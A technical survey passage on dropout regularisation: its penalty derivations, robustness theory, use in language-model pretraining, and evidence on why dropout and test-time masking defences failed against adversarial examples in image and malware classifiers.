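Bishop had shown in 1995 that small additive noise acts as a gradient penalty. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, carried out the corresponding calculation for input dropout in linear and logistic models. The three-word spam filter is a logistic model if we read $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ as its probability that an email is spam. With $y=1$ for spam and $y=0$ for other mail, its loss is

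$$A(s) - ys, \qquad A(s) = \log(1+e^{s}).$$

Now mask the inputs and call the resulting score $\tilde s$. Its average is still $s$, so the term with $y$ does not change on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A(\tilde s) - y\tilde s\big] = A(s) - ys + \Big(\mathbb{E}[A(\tilde s)] - A(s)\Big).$$

The bracket is the dropout penalty. It does not contain the label, and it is never negative because $A$ curves upwards. A Taylor expansion to second order turns it into $\tfrac12 A''(s)$ times the variance of $\tilde s$, where $A''(s) = p(1-p)$. That factor measures the model's uncertainty: it is largest at $p=0.5$ and close to zero for confident predictions. A masked input has mean square $x_j^2/(1-d)$ and mean $x_j$, so its variance is $x_j^2\,d/(1-d)$. Summing over inputs and training examples gives

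$$R(w) \approx \frac12\,\frac{d}{1-d}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\sum_j x_{ij}^2\,w_j^2.$$

(The published variance formula mistakenly includes a factor of one half, but this does not affect the final penalty.) For linear regression with loss $\tfrac12(s-y)^2$, the uncertainty factor is 1 and the penalty formula is exact.

Dropout penalises each squared weight, as weight decay does, but scales the penalty by the squared size of the input and by the model's uncertainty. For the spam email with one mention of each word, the inner sum is the same as for weight decay, 18 for the lopsided filter and 12 for the even one. With half the inputs masked and the threshold left alone, the approximate penalties are 0.41 and 0.27. The exact penalties, computed by listing all eight masks, are 0.70 and 0.45. Dropout therefore favours the even filter, by about the ratio the formula predicts. The gap between the approximate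 and exact figures is consistent with Wager and colleagues' finding that the approximation underestimates the penalty for confident predictions.

### Rare words get off lightly

Dropout does not penalise a weight in an example where its input is zero. Suppose that, in a set of 1,000 documents, one word appears once in each of 10 documents and another appears once in each of 500. If the model is equally uncertain about all the documents, the total penalty on a weight of a given size is 50 times smaller for the rarer word. The rarer word's weight can therefore be about seven times as large for the same penalty. Weight decay penalises weights of the same size equally, however often their words appear.

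Dropout can still leave a model relying heavily on a few inputs if those inputs are rare. If "hurricane" occurs in only 1% of the training emails, dropout puts little pressure on its weight, because the penalty is summed over all the training data. The filter may then depend almost entirely on "hurricane" in the emails that contain it, and losing the word could cause it to misclassify them.

Wager and colleagues presented the same property as an advantage, since rare words are often informative. They simulated data with 50 useful inputs, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 useless inputs that were always active. They trained on 75 examples and repeated the experiment 100 times. On test examples with at least one useful input active, accuracy was 0.73 with dropout and 0.66 with weight decay. Over all test examples, the figures were 0.55 and 0.53, because most examples had no useful input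 active.

They had also scaled the inputs so that rare and common ones had the same expected sum of squares. This scaling, which statistical software often applies by default, removes the fifty-fold difference. The uncertainty factor remains, and it lets a rare input have a large weight if the model's predictions are confident whenever that input is active. According to a footnote, dropout favours only those rare inputs that are "positively co-adapted" with others in this way. This seems to conflict with the original claim that dropout works by preventing co-adaptation, but the two can be reconciled because dropout discourages units that cancel each other while still allowing inputs to agree.

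Making a model more confident can lower the approximate dropout penalty while raising the exact one. Doubling all the weights and the threshold of the lopsided filter, for example, cuts its approximate penalty from 0.41 to 0.09 but raises its exact penalty from 0.70 to 1.30. Helmbold and Long (2015), in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, worked out when the exact penalty stays bounded as the weights grow.

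Suppose "hurricane" is the only word in an email that has a weight in the filter, and the filter has no threshold. With a dropout rate of one half, the word is dropped half the time, and the filter then gives both classes equal probability, for a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The rest of the time the word is kept, and a large weight brings the loss close to zero. As the weight grows, the average loss levels off near 0.35, so it is almost the same for a weight of 1,000 as for a weight of 10. The weight decay penalty would be 10,000 times larger for the weight of 1,000. But if an email contains words that pull in opposite directions, some dropout masks reverse the classification, and the dropout penalty then grows in proportion to the weights without limit.

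Helmbold and Long also showed that dropout's penalty can fall as a single weight moves further from zero, which never happens with weight decay. They constructed data on which dropout does better than weight decay and data on which it does worse.

### Deleting inputs after training

An experiment with deleted inputs is a more direct test of whether training has spread the weight. In 2013, van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues proposed marginalised corrupted features, which replaces random masking with a formula for the average loss over all possible masks. They extended the work in van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*. For a linear model with squared error, the best weights are

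$$w = \Big(\sum_i x_i x_i^\top + \frac{d}{1-d}\,\mathrm{diag}\Big(\sum_i x_i x_i^\top\Big)\Big)^{-1}\sum_i x_i y_i,$$

where diag keeps only the diagonal entries. (The paper prints $d(1-d)$ as the factor here, which contradicts its own table of variances.) For logistic loss there is no such formula, so they minimised an upper bound on the average. Either way, the result is what training on infinitely many masked copies would give, or a bound on it, without making any copies.

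On Amazon product reviews, the method cut test errors by up to 22%. It worked best at dropout rates of 0.8 or 0.9, and errors rose steeply above 0.9. Such heavy masking may have helped because very few words in a review show whether the writer liked the product.

They then trained on all 60,000 MNIST digits and set random pixels of the test images to zero. With half the pixels deleted, the method reduced the error of a logistic classifier by 60%, and that of classifiers with squared and exponential loss by 40% and 47%. The logistic version also beat the feature-deletion game of Globerson and Roweis at every level of deletion, while the other two did so only when many pixels were missing.

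Van der Maaten and colleagues concluded that it is better to prepare for average deletions than for the worst ones. That seems right for random deletions, but it is unsurprising, since they tested on the kind of deletion their method trains for. The comparison doesn't show which method would do better if someone chose which pixels to delete. Like Globerson and Roweis, they also tuned their method separately for each level of deletion, which requires knowing the deletion rate in advance. This is possible in some applications. For example, a search engine may skip an input that takes too long to compute, and its operators can measure how often that happens.

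They attribute the robustness to redundancy, much as Dekel and Shamir had argued for dense weights. Any input may be among the few left after masking, so the model does better if it puts some weight on all of them.

Spreading reliance across inputs only works if the weaker inputs carry information. *Altitude Training* (2014) explicitly makes this a condition of its theory of why dropout helps with text. In its model, dropout deletes random words, so the classifier trains on short documents and later works on full-length ones, like a runner who trains in thin air. If a document's score roughly follows a bell curve, halving the document halves the mean score but shrinks the standard deviation only by a factor of $\sqrt2$. A classifier with a 10% error on half documents should then make about 3.5% errors on whole ones. The proof relies on an assumption the paper calls "fundamental", that the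 useful signal is not concentrated in a few words. The theory therefore does not cover a classifier whose only good clue is a single word, such as "hurricane".

### A worst case of a limited kind

Dropout trains a model for the average over random masks and, in one sense, also for the worst case. Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Machine Learning's Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal* for linear models, logistic models and others of the same type. They set up a game in which an opponent multiplies each input by a random factor. The opponent may choose any distribution for the factors, as long as they are independent of each other and of the data, have a mean of 1, and lie between 0 and $1/(1-d)$. The most damaging distribution the opponent can choose is dropout at rate $d$.

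When all the factors except one are fixed, the loss is a convex function of that factor, so between 0 and $1/(1-d)$ it lies on or below the straight line joining its values at the two ends. The average loss under any permitted distribution is therefore at most the height of that line at 1. A distribution that uses only the two ends reaches this height. Because its mean must be 1, it puts probability $d$ on 0 and $1-d$ on $1/(1-d)$, which is dropout with rescaling. Repeating this step for each input gives the result.

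The dropout loss on the training data is therefore an upper limit on the average loss under any noise in the family. With $d=0.5$, for example, the family includes any independent noise that multiplies each word count by a factor between 0 and 2 and leaves its average unchanged.

The family leaves out most of what worried Globerson and Roweis. It excludes spammers who stop using a word altogether, because that word's factor is then always 0 and doesn't average 1 as required. It excludes an opponent who reads an email before choosing which words to delete, because the noise must be independent of the data. It also excludes adding harmless words to a spam email, because multiplying a count of zero still gives zero. The average loss also depends on whether the noise is independent between inputs. For the even filter and the three-word spam email, the average loss under dropout is 0.50. If the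 three words instead disappear together half the time and double together otherwise, each count has the same distribution as before, but the average loss rises to 1.52.

Nor does the proof carry over to deep networks, because their loss is not a convex function of the inputs.

### What changes in deep networks

For a deep network, the same Taylor expansion still describes small amounts of masking. Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, derived a penalty of this kind for hidden dropout. With a single output $f$, loss $L$ and hidden values $h_j$ in the masked layer, it is

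$$\frac12\,\frac{d}{1-d}\sum_j h_j^2\,L''(f)\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_j}\Big)^2,$$

where $L''$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the output. A further term involves the curvature of the network, and they left it out. In a logistic model with the inputs in place of $h_j$, this is the formula of Wager and colleagues again.

If we mask the inputs of a deep network with squared error $(f-y)^2$, the penalty becomes

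$$\frac{d}{1-d}\sum_j x_j^2\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\Big)^2.$$

Bishop's penalty for additive noise has $\sigma^2$ in place of $x_j^2\,d/(1-d)$, so input dropout is roughly a gradient penalty that weights each input by its squared value. If black is stored as zero, the penalty does not limit the network's sensitivity to a pixel in images where that pixel is black.

Kolomyaki, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking*, obtained a more precise version of this result for a related kind of noise. They multiplied each input by a Gaussian random number with mean 1 in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. The average loss is the loss of a smoothed network, in which the corner of the ReLU is rounded off, plus a penalty of the form above and an error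 term that they bound.

Besides adding a penalty to the average loss, dropout makes the updates noisy, as small batches of examples do, because each training step uses a different mask. Wei, Kakade and Ma called the penalty the explicit effect and the influence of the noise the implicit effect. To separate them, they averaged each update over several masks, which reduces the noise without changing the average loss. In their experiments with language models, averaging worsened performance on new text and adding suitable noise back restored it, so some of dropout's benefit must come from the noise.

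### Dropout without randomness

A deterministic penalty would make dropout easier to control, provided that it penalises the right thing. *Explicit Dropout* (Agrawal, Oleksiienko and Iosifidis, 2026) derives such penalties for transformers, the networks behind current language models. It uses separate penalties for the parts of the attention mechanism, which determines how much each position in a sequence draws on the others, and for the feed-forward layers that follow.

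The results were mixed. On CIFAR-10, the best version reached 86.4% accuracy, against 85.5% for the best version with random masks. On the harder CIFAR-100, random masks did better, with 59.1% against 56.8%. Differences on video and audio tasks were mostly small. All the networks were small, with two or seven layers.

There is also a problem in the derivation. It needs the probability that dropout removes two given inputs together, which is $d^2$ for two different inputs. When both are the same input, the probability is simply $d$, but Agrawal and colleagues use $d^2$ there too. For a linear layer with weight matrix $W$, their penalty then reduces to

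$$\frac{d^2}{2}\sum_i \|W x_i\|_2^2,$$

which measures the size of the layer's output. Apart from the threshold, the lopsided and even spam filters both give 6 for the three-word email, so this penalty is identical for the two. The missing part is exactly what made dropout prefer the even filter. The penalty may still be a useful regulariser, but it does not reproduce dropout's tendency to spread reliance.

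### When the network is very large

The copies of "hurricane" suggested that hidden dropout's masks matter less as a network grows, because there are more units to average over. Maass and Chizat (2026), in *Dropout and Random Gradient Masking Are Asymptotically Equivalent in Large ResNets*, proved this for residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's values. Transformers have this structure too.

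They compared dropout with a method called random gradient masking. This computes the output and the gradient with the whole network and then randomly skips some of the updates. If $g_j$ is the gradient for the weights $z_j$ of unit $j$, and $\tau$ is the step size, the update is

$$z_j \leftarrow z_j - \tau\,\frac{m_j}{1-d}\,g_j,$$

where $m_j$ is 0 with probability $d$ and 1 otherwise. In the limit of many layers and many units per layer, training with dropout and training with gradient masking follow the same path. The noise in the network's output vanishes, and the explicit penalty vanishes with it. Only the random skipping of updates survives.

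In a small check on the digits 4 and 7, the gap between the two methods shrank at the predicted rate as the networks grew. The two methods had nearly the same test losses, and both differed from the losses of networks trained without masks.

The average update under gradient masking equals the ordinary update, so it doesn't add any pressure on the network to depend less on any unit or input. This weakens the case for dropout as a way to control sensitivity. The noise might still steer training towards less sensitive networks, but the theorem doesn't show that it does. Maass and Chizat say it is still largely an open question why gradient masking improves test performance.

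The result assumes a fixed dropout rate, a particular scaling of the weights and step sizes, and a fixed length of training. The full proof covers units that behave more smoothly than standard ones, though Maass and Chizat expect it to extend to standard units. The proof also assumes a fixed embedding dimension, which is the length of the list of values that passes from layer to layer. In practice the embedding dimension grows with the number of units per layer, and a less formal version of the bound then shrinks only with the square root of the number of layers. A network of 100 layers may therefore be some way from the limit. For stochastic depth, a variant that drops whole layers at a time, the bound may not shrink at all in networks of ordinary shape.

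More importantly, the equivalence with plain gradient masking holds only when the masks are inside the network. If dropout also acts on the embedding layer, which converts the inputs into that list of values, its noise does not average away. The same reasoning should apply to masks on the inputs, because adding layers does not add inputs. Anyone who wants dropout to limit a large network's dependence on particular inputs should therefore apply it to the inputs rather than rely on hidden dropout.

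Fernandez Sarmiento also recommends placing dropout early, for a different reason. For a fixed total amount of dropout, masks near the input disturb more of the later layers and so regularise more of the network. In experiments on images, speech and financial data, early placement gave the most consistent gains in plain fully connected networks and smaller gains in transformers. The aim was better accuracy and the masks were on hidden layers, so these results support input dropout at most indirectly.

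### Dropout in current language models

Developers of large language models mostly do without dropout in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *Drop Dropout on Single Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) attribute this to the amount of data, because a model that sees each text about once has little opportunity to overfit. They trained BERT, which fills in missing words, and two sizes of Pythia, which predicts the next word, with different amounts of dropout. The models trained without dropout were better at predicting text and did better on tests of grammar, question answering and inference. Using dropout only early in training was also worse than not using it. The larger Pythia model had 1.4 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and the leading companies seldom publish details of their own training, such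 as whether they use dropout.

The case for dropout is stronger when text is scarce and the model has to train on it repeatedly. Xue and colleagues (2023) found in *To Repeat or Not To Repeat* that dropout reduces the damage from this repetition. Dropout also remains common in fine-tuning, where a developer adapts a trained model using a much smaller set of examples. Maass and Chizat describe the evidence on dropout in large models as divided, and cite 2026 work by Joo and colleagues in which randomly masking the updates worked well at large scale.

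None of these studies tested whether dropout makes a language model less dependent on particular words in its input. Developers judge dropout by its effect on accuracy, and most have stopped using it in pretraining on that basis.

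## Why dropout did not stop adversarial examples, 2013 onwards

About a year after dropout was introduced, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found a weakness it had not fixed. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), they looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a particular wrong label. They found a barely visible change that worked for every image they tried, on every network they studied. One of those networks was AlexNet, an image classifier that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton had trained in 2012 with dropout on its hidden units. In one set of examples, AlexNet labelled every altered photograph an ostrich.

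To find a change $r$ that gives image $x$ the wrong label $l$, they minimised

$$c\,\|r\| + L(x+r,\,l)$$

while keeping every pixel within its legal range. The second term is small when the network answers $l$, and the first keeps the change small. They adjusted $c$ until they had roughly the smallest change that worked.

A comparison with random noise showed how unusual these changes are. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a typical change of about 0.06 per pixel was enough to make two small digit networks misclassify every training image. Random noise about five times as large caused errors on only 4% to 5% of the images. (These two networks used weight decay, not dropout.)

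The changes could also fool a network they were not designed for. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on separate halves of the MNIST digits and altered images to fool one of them. When they enlarged the changes to about 0.1 per pixel, a network trained on the other half misclassified 43% of the images, compared with 2.7% for noise of the same size. The researchers suggested that adversarial examples might lie in tiny pockets, each very improbable but so densely scattered that almost every image is near one.

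### Small changes add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples mainly because they are too linear. Others had blamed extreme nonlinearity, perhaps combined with too little regularisation and too little averaging over models. If they were right, dropout should have been a good remedy, since it regularises a network and approximately averages over versions of it with some units removed.

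Their argument starts with a linear score. Adding a change $\eta$ to the input gives

$$w\cdot(x+\eta) = w\cdot x + w\cdot\eta.$$

Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most $\varepsilon$. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one, which is $\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. The score then moves by

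$$\varepsilon\sum_j |w_j| = \varepsilon\,\|w\|_1.$$

With $n$ inputs and an average absolute weight of $m$, this equals $\varepsilon m n$. For a fixed $m$, the total effect grows in proportion to $n$, even though the limit on each input stays the same. In a digit image with 784 pixels, an average absolute weight of 0.05 and a shift of 0.25, a typical pixel moves the score by 0.0125, and all the pixels together move it by 9.8.

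Neural networks aren't linear, but designers deliberately keep them close to it because nearly linear networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected an attack designed for a linear model to work on a network too. They replaced the weights with the input gradient of the loss:

$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one gradient and one step, whereas the 2013 search had to solve an optimisation problem for each image. For a two-class logistic model, it finds exactly the worst-case change. When the task was telling 3s from 7s, it raised such a model's error from 1.6% to 99%. It also changed the class predicted by GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier, with shifts no bigger than the smallest brightness step an ordinary image file can store.

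The linear account also explains why the same altered image fools several networks. A harmful change only has to point partly along the gradient, and models trained for the same task tend to learn similar weights. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image steadily along the attack direction, the network misclassified it over a long unbroken stretch, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets.

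*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges the linear explanation of adversarial examples. Many networks are piecewise linear, made up of linear regions joined at bends. The study counted the regions along a line from an image to its attacked version and found significantly more than along a line in a random direction. It concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation's basic assumption. That conclusion seems too strong, because the count measures how often the slope changes but not by how much, and a network's output can still rise steadily through many slight bends. The result does rule out the simplest version of the explanation, in which an image and its adversarial counterpart lie in the same linear region. It does not affect the arithmetic for linear models, which are also vulnerable to adversarial examples.

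### Dropout, noise and adversarial training on digits

Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on MNIST in several ways and tested them with the one-step attack at $\varepsilon = 0.25$. People can still read the digits easily after a change of that size. Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several weighted sums, and the standard version of the network used dropout.

| Training | Error on attacked images | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
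|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Random noise of +0.25 or −0.25 on each pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Random noise anywhere between −0.25 and 0.25 | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Adversarial training | 17.9% | 81.4% |

The maxout network trained with dropout misclassified less than 1% of intact images but 89.4% of images under attack, so dropout is not enough to stop adversarial examples. The experiment had no matching network without dropout, so we can't tell from it whether dropout helped a little, made no difference or did harm.

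Adversarial training was the only method that made much difference. At each step, half of the training loss came from the original images and half from adversarial images newly generated using the network's current weights. The adversarially trained network had 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the training method. The 82.1% accuracy is only an upper limit on the network's robustness, because it was measured against the same one-step attack used in training.

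Random noise fails as a defence because its effects on the score mostly cancel. It was natural to try, since it fills the region in which the attacker may move. For a linear score, noise of $\pm\varepsilon$ on each input typically moves the score by about $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. With 784 weights of equal size, the worst-case change is 28 times larger. No realistic number of noisy copies will include a change close to that size, and about half of the copies will be easier to classify than the original image.

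Bishop's result leads to the same conclusion. Training with small noise penalises the squared L2 norm of the gradient, but the harm from this attack depends on the L1 norm. A linear classifier with a single weight of 1 and one with 784 weights of 1/28 both have an L2 norm of 1, so the noise penalty is the same for both, but their L1 norms are 1 and 28.

Dropout's masks are an even poorer match for the attack, because setting a pixel to zero can only remove ink from an MNIST digit. Most of the image is background pixels, which are stored as zero, so input dropout doesn't change them, but an attacker can brighten all of them.

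Model averaging did not help much either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks with different starting weights and dropout masks, then combined them. The group misclassified 91.1% of images when the attack targeted all twelve networks, and 87.9% when it targeted only one. Averaging removes errors that differ between networks, but these networks are vulnerable in mostly the same directions.

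### Deleted inputs and shifted inputs

An invented example shows why a method that protects against deleted inputs may not protect against small shifts in them, and may even make those shifts more harmful. Suppose that one input carries a signal of 1 and a hundred others carry a signal of 0.1 each. A linear classifier's score is the weighted sum of these inputs, and its answer is correct if the score is above zero. Three such classifiers each use a different training penalty, and each has the weights that minimise its penalty while giving a score of exactly 1 on the intact input.

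For a linear score, dropout's penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared contributions $w_j x_j$. With one strong input of 1, 100 weak inputs of 0.1 and a fixed total score of 1, that sum is smallest when all 101 contributions are equal, at about 0.0099 each. The weights are then $1/(101\,x_j)$, so each weak input gets ten times the weight of the strong one. Ridge, which penalises squared weights, makes each weight proportional to its input, giving 0.5 for the strong input and 0.05 for each weak one. The L1 norm is smallest when all the weight is on the strong input, because each unit of weight there adds most to the score.

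| Penalty | Weight on the strong input | Weight on each weak input | L1 norm | Score without the strong input | Score if every input moves 0.15 the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.0099 | 0.099 | 9.91 | 0.99 | −0.49 |
| Ridge | 0.5 | 0.05 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.175 |
| Smallest L1 norm | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.85 |

The order in the last column reverses the order in the column before it. The dropout classifier is barely affected by losing its best input, but it is the only one of the three that the shift defeats. To avoid relying on the strong input, it must put large weights on weak ones, and an attacker can use all of those weights at once. Protecting a classifier against deleted inputs can therefore make it more vulnerable to small changes spread over many inputs.

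Larger scores might have offset some of the harm for Dekel and Shamir's dense weights, but here all three classifiers start from the same score.

A test with random noise would not expose the problem. If each input moves by 0.15 in a random direction, the dropout classifier's score still averages 1, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The score would have to fall by nearly seven standard deviations to cause an error.

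The conflict arises only when the inputs have signals of unequal strength. In the spam email that mentioned each of three words once, the inputs were equally strong, so spreading the lopsided filter's weight evenly left its L1 norm at 6.

The size of the shift also matters, because 0.15 is larger than the weak signals and reverses every one of them. With shifts below about 0.1, all three classifiers still give the right answer, although the dropout classifier has the smallest margin. If the attack is limited by the Euclidean length of the change instead, dropout is slightly more robust than the sparse classifier, which has the smallest L1 norm. The shortest change that brings the score to zero has a length of 1.01 for dropout, 1 for the sparse classifier and 1.41 for ridge.

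The example also treats each signal as a constant. Real inputs vary from one data point to the next, and dropout's penalty includes that variation because it depends on the average squared input. If every input varies around its signal with a standard deviation of 1, the weights that minimise dropout's penalty for an average score of 1 are 0.34 on the strong input and 0.066 on each weak one, which is closer to the ridge weights. The average score is then 0.66 without the strong input and −0.05 under the shift, so the trade-off remains but is much milder.

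Real training also has to fit many data points, and a hundred weak inputs together may make a classifier more accurate than one strong input can. The example also doesn't prove anything about deep networks, where hidden dropout acts on internal values and the gradient changes from image to image.

An L1 penalty was also hard to apply to deep networks. When Goodfellow and colleagues put one on the first layer of their maxout network, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too strong, and the network got stuck with more than 5% error on its training images. Weaker penalties did not improve its accuracy on unaltered images. The researchers do not report how these networks performed under attack.

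Adversarial training uses the L1 norm differently. For a logistic model with score $s(x)$ and a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, training on the worst shifts means minimising

$$\log\!\big(1 + e^{\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y\,s(x)}\big).$$

(The published formula also multiplies the L1 term by $y$, which is correct only for the positive class.) Because the L1 term is inside the loss, its effect fades once an example's margin is comfortably larger than $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. An ordinary L1 penalty keeps pushing the weights down however large the margin is. In a deep network, this penalty also overestimates what an attacker can do, because no single change to the image can fully exploit every unit's weights at once.

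### Later tests of training with dropout

Later researchers tested networks trained with and without dropout, the comparison missing in 2014. They turned dropout off during the tests discussed here, so the attacker faced an ordinary network with fixed weights. (Leaving it on raises separate problems.) None of these studies used an adaptive attack, but this matters less than usual for plain dropout, because a network with no randomness or added defence gives an attacker little to adapt to. The strength of the attack still matters a good deal.

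Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with several dropout rates and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method. The network trained without dropout classified 89.8% of unaltered images correctly, and 56.4% when the attack shifted pixels by at most 2 of the 255 brightness levels. Training with dropout left accuracy under attack about the same. An adversarially trained network scored 70.9% against attacks of the same size, but only 75.0% on unaltered images.

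A one-step attack is weak, so all these accuracies are upper limits. The finding is still fairly good evidence against dropout, since a method that doesn't help against a weak attack is unlikely to help against a strong one. The dropout results appear only as curves, so differences of a point or two may not be visible. The networks with dropout also had a longer training schedule than the one without it.

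*Group-Wise Dynamic Dropout Based on Latent Semantic Variations* (Ke, Wen and colleagues, 2020) uses the strongest attack in this group. It tests networks against the one-step attack and against ten steps of projected gradient descent, which takes small gradient steps and keeps the total change within the limit. Both attacks use the networks' weights. The table gives the share of initially correct images that stayed correct after an attack of size 0.03.

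| Images and attack | No dropout | Ordinary dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), one step | 36.35% | 31.43% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ten steps | 8.98% | 2.54% |
| CIFAR-100, one step | 24.16% | 24.51% |
| CIFAR-100, ten steps | 7.53% | 9.25% |

Dropout worsened the results on the clothing images and made little difference on CIFAR-100. With ten attack steps, both networks lost more than 90% of their correct answers on both datasets. The images were scaled differently, so the size 0.03 in the table is about 8 brightness levels for the clothing images and 2 for CIFAR-100.

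Ke and colleagues also report that their variant, which drops groups of related features at different rates, kept 59.96% of the CIFAR-100 images correct under the ten-step attack. A gain of 50 percentage points from a change to dropout would be remarkable, but gradient masking could also explain it. They did not run an adaptive attack that might have ruled out masking, so the gain is weak evidence about dropout in general.

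*Robustness of Sparsely Distributed Representations to Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports a more favourable result. A dropout rate of 0.05 made digit classifiers slightly more robust, while higher rates made them less robust. The experiment used 100 networks at each rate, so its results are less likely to be due to chance than those of most such tests. But each network had only 20 hidden units, so a rate of 0.05 removes one unit at a time on average. The attack was again the one-step method, with sizes from 0 to 0.3, and robustness was measured as average accuracy over all sizes, including 0, where there is no attack. The paper calls dropout's usefulness against such attacks "quite limited".

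It also measured how much each hidden unit helped recognise several different digits. Dropout increased this overlap over a wide range of dropout rates, and networks with more overlap tended to be less robust. This resembles the invented example, in which spreading reliance across inputs made the classifier easier to attack. However, the result is a correlation among very small networks, and the overlap concerns hidden units, not inputs.

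Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness*, give a theoretical reason to expect dropout to help. Two pixels interact if the presence of one changes how much the other contributes to the output. With $v(S)$ for the network's output when only the pixels in the set $S$ are visible, the interaction of pixels $i$ and $j$ is

$$\big[v(S\cup\{i,j\}) - v(S\cup\{j\})\big] - \big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

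An interaction's order is the number of other pixels in $S$. Ren and colleagues attacked photograph classifiers with projected gradient descent, using changes of up to 32 brightness levels, and found that the attacks mainly disrupted high-order interactions, which involve a large part of the image. They also proved that input dropout mainly removes these interactions. Intuitively, if 30% of the image is masked, a pattern that depends on ten particular pixels remains intact only about 3% of the time, while one that depends on two remains intact about half the time. They infer that training with masked images pushes a network towards simpler patterns that are harder to attack.

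Their experiment doesn't test that inference. They took finished adversarial images, masked random pixels, filled the gaps with the average of the surrounding pixels and checked whether the network then classified the images correctly. With 30% of the pixels masked, three standard networks did so for 44% to 56% of the images. The networks had not been specially trained on masked inputs, and the attack did not account for the masking. The attack also stopped as soon as the network misclassified an image, so many of the images were probably only just misclassified, and a slight blur may have been enough to restore the correct answer.

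The theory also doesn't fully explain robustness, because linear classifiers are very easy to attack even though a linear score has no interactions, meaning that each input contributes the same amount whatever else is visible. (Ren and colleagues measure interactions in the logarithm of the probability, which isn't quite linear even for a linear classifier.) Removing complex interactions may remove one source of weakness, but it can't stop many small, separate effects from adding up.

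Measurements of how dropout affects the decision boundary, the surface where a network's answer changes from one class to another, are mixed. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, trained networks with dropout rates from 0 to 0.5 on the last hidden layer. To estimate how much boundary lies near the training images, they moved images by random amounts and counted how often a one-step attack of size 0.002 to 0.003 then changed the answer. In convolutional networks, the usual design for images, the amount of boundary near the training data fell to a minimum at or just before the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. The amount in the region between classes generally rose with the dropout rate. Fully connected networks showed no consistent pattern.

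Burfitt and colleagues used the attack only to measure how much of the boundary lies near the data, and they report no robust accuracy, so the smaller boundary they found does not establish robustness. Their estimate can also be too low wherever the gradient is so small that the attack fails. More importantly, it starts from random displacements. In the invented example, random shifts of up to 0.15 per input would almost never bring the dropout classifier within 0.003 of its boundary, so a count of this kind would find practically no boundary nearby, even though a coordinated shift of 0.102 is enough to cross it.

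## Deleting inputs at test time, 2016 onwards

Dropout is normally turned off after training, so an attacker who has the weights knows exactly which network will process the altered input. If dropout stays on, the attacker must design the change without knowing which inputs or hidden units will be dropped. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers built several defences on this uncertainty. Attacks that average over the randomness defeated some of the best-known defences, but combining random deletion with a vote led to a proof of robustness.

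### Keeping the masks on

Random feature nullification, an early defence from 2016, sets a random share of the inputs to zero both in training and at test time. In *Adversary Resistant Deep Neural Networks with an Application to Malware Detection*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2017) tested it on a detector with 10,000 yes-or-no inputs from Windows audit logs, each recording whether a program had triggered a certain event or short sequence of events. The attacker could add up to ten of these to a malicious program's record but could not remove any, because that might break the malware.

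| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on altered malware |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.99% | 30.00% |
| Dropout in training only | 93.16% | 13.96% |
| Adversarial training | 92.68% | 26.07% |
| 80% of inputs nullified, in training and in use | 93.08% | 62.30% |

Wang, Guo and colleagues argued that an attacker who doesn't know the mask can't compute the input gradient, and so has to guess the mask. With half the inputs masked, only a quarter of the intended changes would fall on inputs that both the guessed mask and the real one keep. But an attacker can average the gradients from many random masks, which covers every input. Deletion by itself doesn't favour the defender either. An 80% mask hides eight of the ten added events on average, but also 80% of the genuine evidence, so the balance between them stays about the same. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware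 Classification* (2019) later tested the method on malware and found that its results varied a lot, which the paper attributed to the method's randomness.

Dhillon and colleagues masked hidden units instead. Their method, stochastic activation pruning, mostly removes units with small values, so a developer can add it to a finished network without retraining. For a layer with values $h_j$, it makes $r$ random draws, each of which picks unit $j$ with probability $p_j = |h_j|/\sum_k |h_k|$. A unit survives if at least one draw picks it, which has probability

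$$q_j = 1-(1-p_j)^r.$$

Dividing the surviving values by $q_j$ preserves their averages. In a layer of 100 equal units, 100 draws keep about 63.

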